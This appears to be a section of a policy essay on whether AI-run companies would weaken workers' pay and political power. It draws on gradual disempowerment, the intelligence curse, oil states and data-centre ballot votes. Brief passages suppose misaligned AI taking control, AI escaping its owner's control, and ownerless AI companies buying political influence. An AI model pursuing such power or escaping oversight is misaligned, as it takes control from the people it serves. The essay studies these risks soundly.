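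Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, found it hard to separate the parts of the argument, including how easily machines replace workers and who really pays a tax. The second depends on the first. While machines still need people, a tax on capital can lower wages, because investors buy less equipment for people to use. Once machines can do everything, workers have much less to lose from the tax.

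Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, but land and other natural resources bring in only about 5% of global income, so taxing them couldn't replace taxes on wages. A flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving, and owners would pay it when they spent their profits. However, owners who reinvested nearly all their profits would pay little for decades while their share of the economy grew.

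If income shifts to computing, as Restrepo predicts, a tax on computing would follow it. Data centres are large and easy to find, and an insurer that never had employees would pay the tax like any other insurer. But the tax would also fall on hospitals that use AI to read scans. Customers could avoid it by renting computing abroad, unless the government taxed computing used in the country as well as computing located there. Revenue would also fall if better algorithms did the same work with less computing.

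Restrepo also suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. In a version that Imas calls universal basic capital, everyone owns shares. Imas sees one advantage over a monthly cheque, which a new government could cancel, but notes that the shares would take time to pay off. It is also hard to know which shares to buy. If the government gave everyone shares in Anthropic and an unknown robotics company took over the economy, those shares might be worth little. Many of the fastest-growing companies aren't on the stock market.

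A government can decide how to raise money separately from how to share it out. As Trammell pointed out, it could tax consumption, buy shares at the market price and give them to everyone, without seizing any particular company.

### Jobs and pay so far

Some companies already say that AI is replacing their workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of them unnecessary. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, and AI was cited as a main cause in over half the cases. But companies' explanations are weak evidence. Patel suggested in the interview that some of these were ordinary layoffs blamed on AI, and Imas warned that companies may cut jobs just to look up to date.

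Employment figures are hard to interpret too. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, discusses data on software developers and customer service workers of different ages since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The changes that people attribute to AI began surprisingly early, given how little AI could do in 2022. Rising interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work may also have contributed.

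Other evidence is mixed. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which companies exposed to AI hired fewer junior workers, while senior employment held steady or grew. Studies of the whole economy found little change, though most of this research predates AI agents. In June 2026, Imas saw at most slight weakness in hiring for junior software developers.

The labour share has long been around 60%, and economists disagree about whether it has fallen in recent decades. Imas mentioned research that found no long-term fall when the accounting rules stayed the same. The labour share can also fall for reasons other than automation, such as higher profits in an industry that has always had few workers.

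The employment figures and the labour share combine fully AI-run companies with human-led companies that use AI and companies that hardly use it, so neither isolates the effect of the fully AI-run ones. If fully AI-run companies produced 0.1% of national income and paid no wages, they would lower a labour share of 60% by only about 0.06 percentage points. Economists could learn more by following individual industries and checking whether companies with employees lose sales and close after an AI-run rival arrives.

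## Political power and social stability

Falling wages would do less harm if governments taxed AI-run companies, shared out the proceeds or limited what the companies could do. Premise 7 is that political institutions would not do enough of this. People who accept this premise often say AI-run companies would destabilise society, but they can mean anything from a bad recession to the end of human control.

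### Five kinds of destabilisation

| Outcome | What would be good evidence of it | What would be weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid job loss | The share of adults with a job falls by several percentage points in a few years, and companies with employees close after losing sales to AI-run rivals | Layoffs that companies blame on AI |
| Fiscal crisis | A government misses payments, or suddenly cuts pensions and services because tax revenue has fallen | A budget deficit, which many rich countries have in ordinary years |
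| Unrest | Riots, political violence or long general strikes, mostly in places that lost jobs to AI | Peaceful protests and angry election results |
| Governments that stop responding | Large majorities keep asking for something that AI-run companies oppose, and don't get it even after they vote in a new government | One lost vote in parliament |
| Permanent loss of human control | Nobody can change what the companies do or close them, and there is no realistic way to regain that power | Heavy use of AI in business and government |

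Grey and Segerie class mass unemployment and political upheaval as catastrophes that societies can recover from, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as one that they can't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to the loss of control. People often delegate decisions without losing power, because they can change the rules or take the decisions back. They are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

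A government could check every year whether it could still close the country's largest AI-run company, and what people would have to go without if it did. If closing the company would cut off food or electricity, that would be an early warning of a permanent loss of political power, since nobody can directly observe that a loss is permanent.

Unrest could also make people less likely to lose political power. If AI-run companies put millions of people out of work within two years, the unrest might force governments to act while they still needed those people's work and taxes. Enough people might never protest at once if the same jobs disappeared over forty years.

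### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people force them to, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The paper puts more weight on a less visible reason, which is that these systems can't function without people.

A state needs people to pay taxes, so it gains from educating them and keeping them healthy. It needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. It also needs officials and judges, who use discretion in applying the law. Even dictators depend on people in these ways. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian governments because they needed skilled workers, and both later became democracies.

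AI could reduce all of these needs. If AI-run companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose little revenue by neglecting its citizens. If drones and surveillance software did much of the police's work, fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order.

Companies depend on people too. Employees can strike, leave for a rival or tell a journalist what their employer is hiding. A fully AI-run company has no employees to do any of this. It still has customers, but people who have lost their wages can't put much pressure on a company by shopping elsewhere.

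Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can write, spread and act on ideas, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human followers. AI could also be much faster than any advertising agency at finding out what persuades people.

The paper argues that the economy can shape the state and culture as well as be shaped by them, so they might not correct an economy that stopped serving people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. AI-run insurers could similarly spend their profits on lobbying for weaker rules, then use the extra profits to lobby for even weaker ones.

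If a government taxes AI-run companies and pays everyone an income, people can meet their basic needs but may lose political power. They could previously put pressure on the government by threatening to stop working or paying taxes. That threat is weaker once the government no longer depends on their work and taxes, and the government can now threaten to stop paying the income they depend on.

All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder version, in which people stay rich but have less and less say, from one in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing either.

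The paper describes how people could lose influence but doesn't estimate how likely this is or how fast it would happen. That depends largely on how much governments treat people well because they need them, and how much because of elections, laws and moral beliefs, which might survive without that need. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer some evidence, because their governments need their citizens' work less than most governments do.

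### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases its argument on a comparison with rentier states, countries whose governments get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people. Many of these countries have grown more slowly and stayed poorer than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, because once states and companies can earn their money from AI, they will have less reason to invest in people.

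A government has less financial incentive to fund schools if AI reduces the wages it taxes. In a hypothetical example, a government spends $50 billion a year on schools, and closing them would eventually cut its revenue from wage taxes by 10%. If those taxes bring in $800 billion a year, closing the schools would save $50 billion but lose $80 billion. If AI has reduced wages so far that the taxes bring in only $100 billion, closing the schools would still save $50 billion but lose only $10 billion.

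Drago and Laine accept that powerful institutions look after people for two reasons: people make them money, and people can threaten their hold on power. No elected government would close every school to save money, because parents could still vote it out even if people no longer made it money.

They think the curse could be worse with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so its producers have a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to guard the wells and run the ministries. AI keeps improving and could eventually do those jobs. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

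### Testing the comparison on three oil producers

Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest and healthiest in the world. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the state took a large part in oil production, taxed it heavily and later set up the fund. The oil companies, including the state's own, did not simply take over. A study of Statoil, the national oil company, found that the government was able to restrain it at a few key moments, according to a summary by PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford University.

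But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway also gets about 70% of its public revenue from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its companies, army and ministries. Norway's example shows that a democracy can manage a huge source of income well, but not what happens when a government hardly needs its people.

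Authoritarian oil producers differ more from one another than the theory suggests. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both very poor in the 1970s and each ruled by one man for decades afterwards.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person per year, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
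| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

Oman's sultan spent oil money on hospitals and schools, while in Equatorial Guinea it went to the president's small circle. Some writers on AI overlook this difference. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, states that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality, which was one of the fastest anywhere.

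Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising shared the money to prevent one. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a long rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people in an authoritarian country with advanced AI, since a ruler who could spot every plot and defeat any crowd with drones would have little to fear. A ruler who had already shared the money could also stop doing so.

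Researchers still disagree about how general the resource curse is. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, increases some kinds of corruption and is linked to violent conflict in poorer countries. The effects on authoritarian rule and conflict seem to date only from the 1970s. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner suggest that the political curse may exist only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

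Simon Lermen, an early commenter on the essays on the forum LessWrong, objected that Norway and Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, differ in too many ways for a useful comparison. Their side replied with historical research on how a state's sources of income shape its institutions. In nineteenth-century Peru, for instance, the government could fund itself by selling guano, a natural fertiliser, so it abolished other taxes and never built an efficient administration.

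Oman and Equatorial Guinea had very similar incomes per person, so comparing them partly answers Lermen's argument. Their very different results also weaken the intelligence curse as a prediction. On this evidence, premise 7 looks most plausible for countries that are already authoritarian. An established democracy would start with a better chance, but no oil state has been able to do without human soldiers and officials, so the effect of that change is untested.

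### Votes, taxes and ownership

People could still vote even if no company needed their work, and votes can be enough to protect a group. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments are reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. However, pensioners live in countries that need younger workers, and most of those workers expect to retire one day. Votes alone would be much less likely to protect a whole population without economic power.

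Kulveit and colleagues describe a country where people still elect politicians, but the politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is. A new government could then change less than its voters expected. This would be hard to notice while elections were still taking place, so the paper suggests tracking how complex laws become, how much of the legal and security work AI does, and whether votes still affect policy.

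*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts its point about culture but not its economic argument as stated. People could own shares in the whole economy, and governments could tax whatever AI produced. The owners of AI-run companies are also citizens who need clean air and safe streets.

This works if ownership is widespread and lasts. Owners who can afford private security and their own islands share fewer of other people's problems, and people in countries without large AI companies may own very little. Ownership can also lose its political value. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs even though it began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth. But many of those families stayed rich for generations, and most people would consider that a fairly mild loss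 of power.

Governments could also tax or close a company that caused harm. But useful restrictions cost companies money. If requiring human approval for every large decision makes companies 20% less profitable, those companies have a strong reason to evade the rule, lobby against it or move to another jurisdiction. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such rules mostly as stopgaps, and think the rules would need international agreement. *Position* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after people whose taxes no longer fund them.

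Kulveit's 2025 essay *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares these replies to a shell game because each one leaves the problem to another system. Economists expect the state to fix the economy, and political scientists expect culture to keep the state accountable. Each reply is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture would all be coming to depend less on people at the same time.

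The essay is right that a remedy can't rely on an institution that is failing for the same reason. But it doesn't show that all institutions would fail equally fast. If courts and elections still worked ten years after wages collapsed, there might be enough time to set up a sovereign wealth fund like Norway's and write it into the constitution.

AI could also strengthen voters and regulators. Sharp and colleagues expect widely available agents to help people draft policy proposals, run campaigns and claim benefits they are entitled to. A regulator could use AI to read every contract an AI-run insurer signs, which no human staff could do. But a company with a million agents could flood a public consultation with comments or send each voter a different argument. Which side gains more probably depends on who can afford more and better agents, and a government can influence that by buying computing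 power for its agencies.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes things worse, such as profits that pay for lobbying, but none that makes things better. In both scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, which Jedlička considers unrealistic given how often people have fought over new technology.

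People also respond to what they expect. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Voters who expect AI-run companies to take their jobs might likewise restrict those companies before any of them has much of the market. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

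The possibility of resistance is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but resistance can fail or make things worse. A government that faces riots might share the profits of AI-run companies, or it might buy more surveillance from them.

Other critics think the gradual story focuses on the wrong danger. Lermen argued that AI able to do every job would also be able to build weapons, so people might lose control of it long before unemployment became their main problem. Another commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* thought that if misaligned AI didn't take control, people were more likely to lose power through AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying than through economic pressure, which works slowly. The reply was that coups and lobbying become much easier once most people have no economic role. For example, a general planning a coup today has to worry about a national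 strike, which wouldn't matter in an economy that ran without workers.

### What happened after earlier job losses

Historical cases show how people react while they are losing economic power, but not how they would fare without it. In 1830, farm workers across southern England rioted and smashed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found far more riots in parishes where newspaper advertisements showed that farmers had the machines. Few people in England could vote at the time. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and the following year Parliament extended the vote to more men.

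The riots therefore seem to have helped make the government more responsive, much as the fear of revolt did in Oman. They worked because the authorities couldn't be sure of suppressing future riots, but AI might give them that certainty.

The best modern evidence comes from the growth of Chinese exports, which economists call the China shock. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that import competition from China eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. These losses resemble between-firm displacement, because many workers lost their jobs when a distant competitor took their employer's customers. In the hardest-hit places, government benefits rose but replaced only a small part of the lost income.

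Competition from Chinese imports had large political effects. Autor, David Dorn and colleagues studied American elections from 2000 to 2016 and found strong, though not definitive, evidence that areas exposed to these imports moved to the right in presidential elections. In elections to Congress, some exposed areas elected more conservative Republicans and others more liberal Democrats. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that more exposed British regions gave more support to leaving the European Union, and that exposed regions in 15 western European countries moved towards nationalist parties. In the British regions that suffered most, even people whose own jobs weren't at risk, such as pensioners, voted differently.

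So the displaced workers had plenty of political influence, and governments eventually responded. But the United States imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods only in 2018, almost seventeen years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Autor and colleagues found that those tariffs produced no clear gain in jobs in the protected industries, and that other countries' retaliation reduced employment elsewhere. Support for the president who had imposed the tariffs still rose in the protected areas.

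This evidence suggests two ways premise 7 could come true without anyone taking away the right to vote. First, governments could respond too late. In the market-selection example, AI-run companies with a growth rate 0.5 a year higher than their rivals' went from 1% to 50% of a market in nine years, about half the time it took to get the tariffs. Second, governments could respond with a popular policy that doesn't help.

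AI-run companies might provoke a faster political response than the China shock, the loss of American jobs to Chinese imports, because the losses could be much larger. The China shock eliminated at most about 200,000 jobs a year, or 0.13% of the workforce. If AI-run companies displaced 1% of workers a year, the losses would be more than seven times as large and would affect lawyers and accountants in big cities as well as factory workers in small towns. Voters could blame a foreign country for the China shock, whereas AI-run companies might be domestic and have owners who donate heavily to both parties.

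### Local votes against data centres

Voters have already begun to resist the data centres that AI runs on. On November 3, 2026, local ballots in ten American states included 41 measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters approved 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

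The voters' main concerns were local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental groups had campaigned against for years.

In Texas, the new senator, James Talarico, had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which could cost a projected $3.3 billion. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a temporary ban on building data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes a community organiser who said rural voters were angry that officials closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. This is close to what *The Intelligence Curse* predicts governments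 will do, but voters in Texas punished officials for it.

The AI industry lost these votes almost everywhere, despite having far more money than its opponents, which is evidence that people would not let it do whatever it wanted. AI-run companies need computing power, so voters who can block data centres have some power over them.

The November 2026 results are weaker evidence about AI-run companies, which weren't on the ballot. An AI-run insurer might have no building to picket, unlike a large, noisy data centre. Its customers would see lower premiums, and the people it put out of work might be spread across a hundred towns. A town that rejects a data centre keeps its quiet and its water even if the company builds elsewhere, but banning an AI-run insurer from one town would save hardly any jobs. Every voter also lived in a country that still needed its people's work and taxes, so the results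 don't show whether their votes would count for as much if it didn't.

### A few owners or none

If AI-run companies took over much of the economy, they might belong to a few people or, eventually, to nobody. Critics of premise 7 are right that owners are human, but this is more reassuring for some of the five outcomes than for others.

Drago and Laine fear that concentrated ownership would make society permanently static. Today a rich investor still has to find and persuade talented people, and some of those people become rich and powerful themselves. If money could buy any amount of talent in the form of AI, newcomers would have nothing to offer that the rich couldn't buy. In Drago and Laine's best case, society resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people's influence depends on what their families owned before AI replaced workers. In a worse case, a few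 trillionaires have almost unlimited power.

If a few people owned most of these companies, they would have the means and the motive to capture a government. They could fund parties, buy news organisations and threaten to move their companies abroad. If five people controlled the companies that paid most of a country's taxes, its finance minister would be under strong pressure to accommodate them. Concentrated ownership could therefore lead directly to governments that stop responding to their citizens.

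A human owner's power has familiar limits. Owners quarrel with one another, care what their children think of them, and eventually die. A court can order an owner to sell a company, and the police can arrest one who refuses. Antitrust laws and inheritance taxes exist because earlier societies also faced concentrated wealth and power, though in a milder form.

A company with no owner would lack these weaknesses. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines robots that become legal persons in 2030, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They become the main producers and consumers, and people end up as a minority of customers and voters. Robots are unlikely to be given the vote, but ownerless companies could become powerful without it by spending money to influence elections.

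Companies without owners could also grow faster, since nobody would take money out. If two companies start at the same size and earn 10% a year, but one pays half its profit to its owner, the ownerless one will be about ten times as large after fifty years. Its wealth would never pass to quarrelling heirs, and nobody would have a personal reason to change its goals if they proved harmful.

Ownerless companies would be more dangerous than concentrated ownership if they became common, because their power could be much harder to reverse, but they are much less likely to become common soon. No law yet openly allows a company without any people behind it, and the founders of AI-run companies mostly want to get rich, which they can't do by giving the company away. Concentrated ownership requires neither a change in the law nor an AI that escapes its owner's control, so it is probably the more urgent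 problem.

Concentrated ownership could also lead to companies that no human controls. An owner without heirs might leave a company to a trust with instructions to let the AI run it forever, or might stop paying attention to a company that makes money without help. A government could prevent some of this by requiring every company to have a living human owner who can sell it, change its goals or close it. But that rule wouldn't reduce concentration, because ten people could own every company and still comply.
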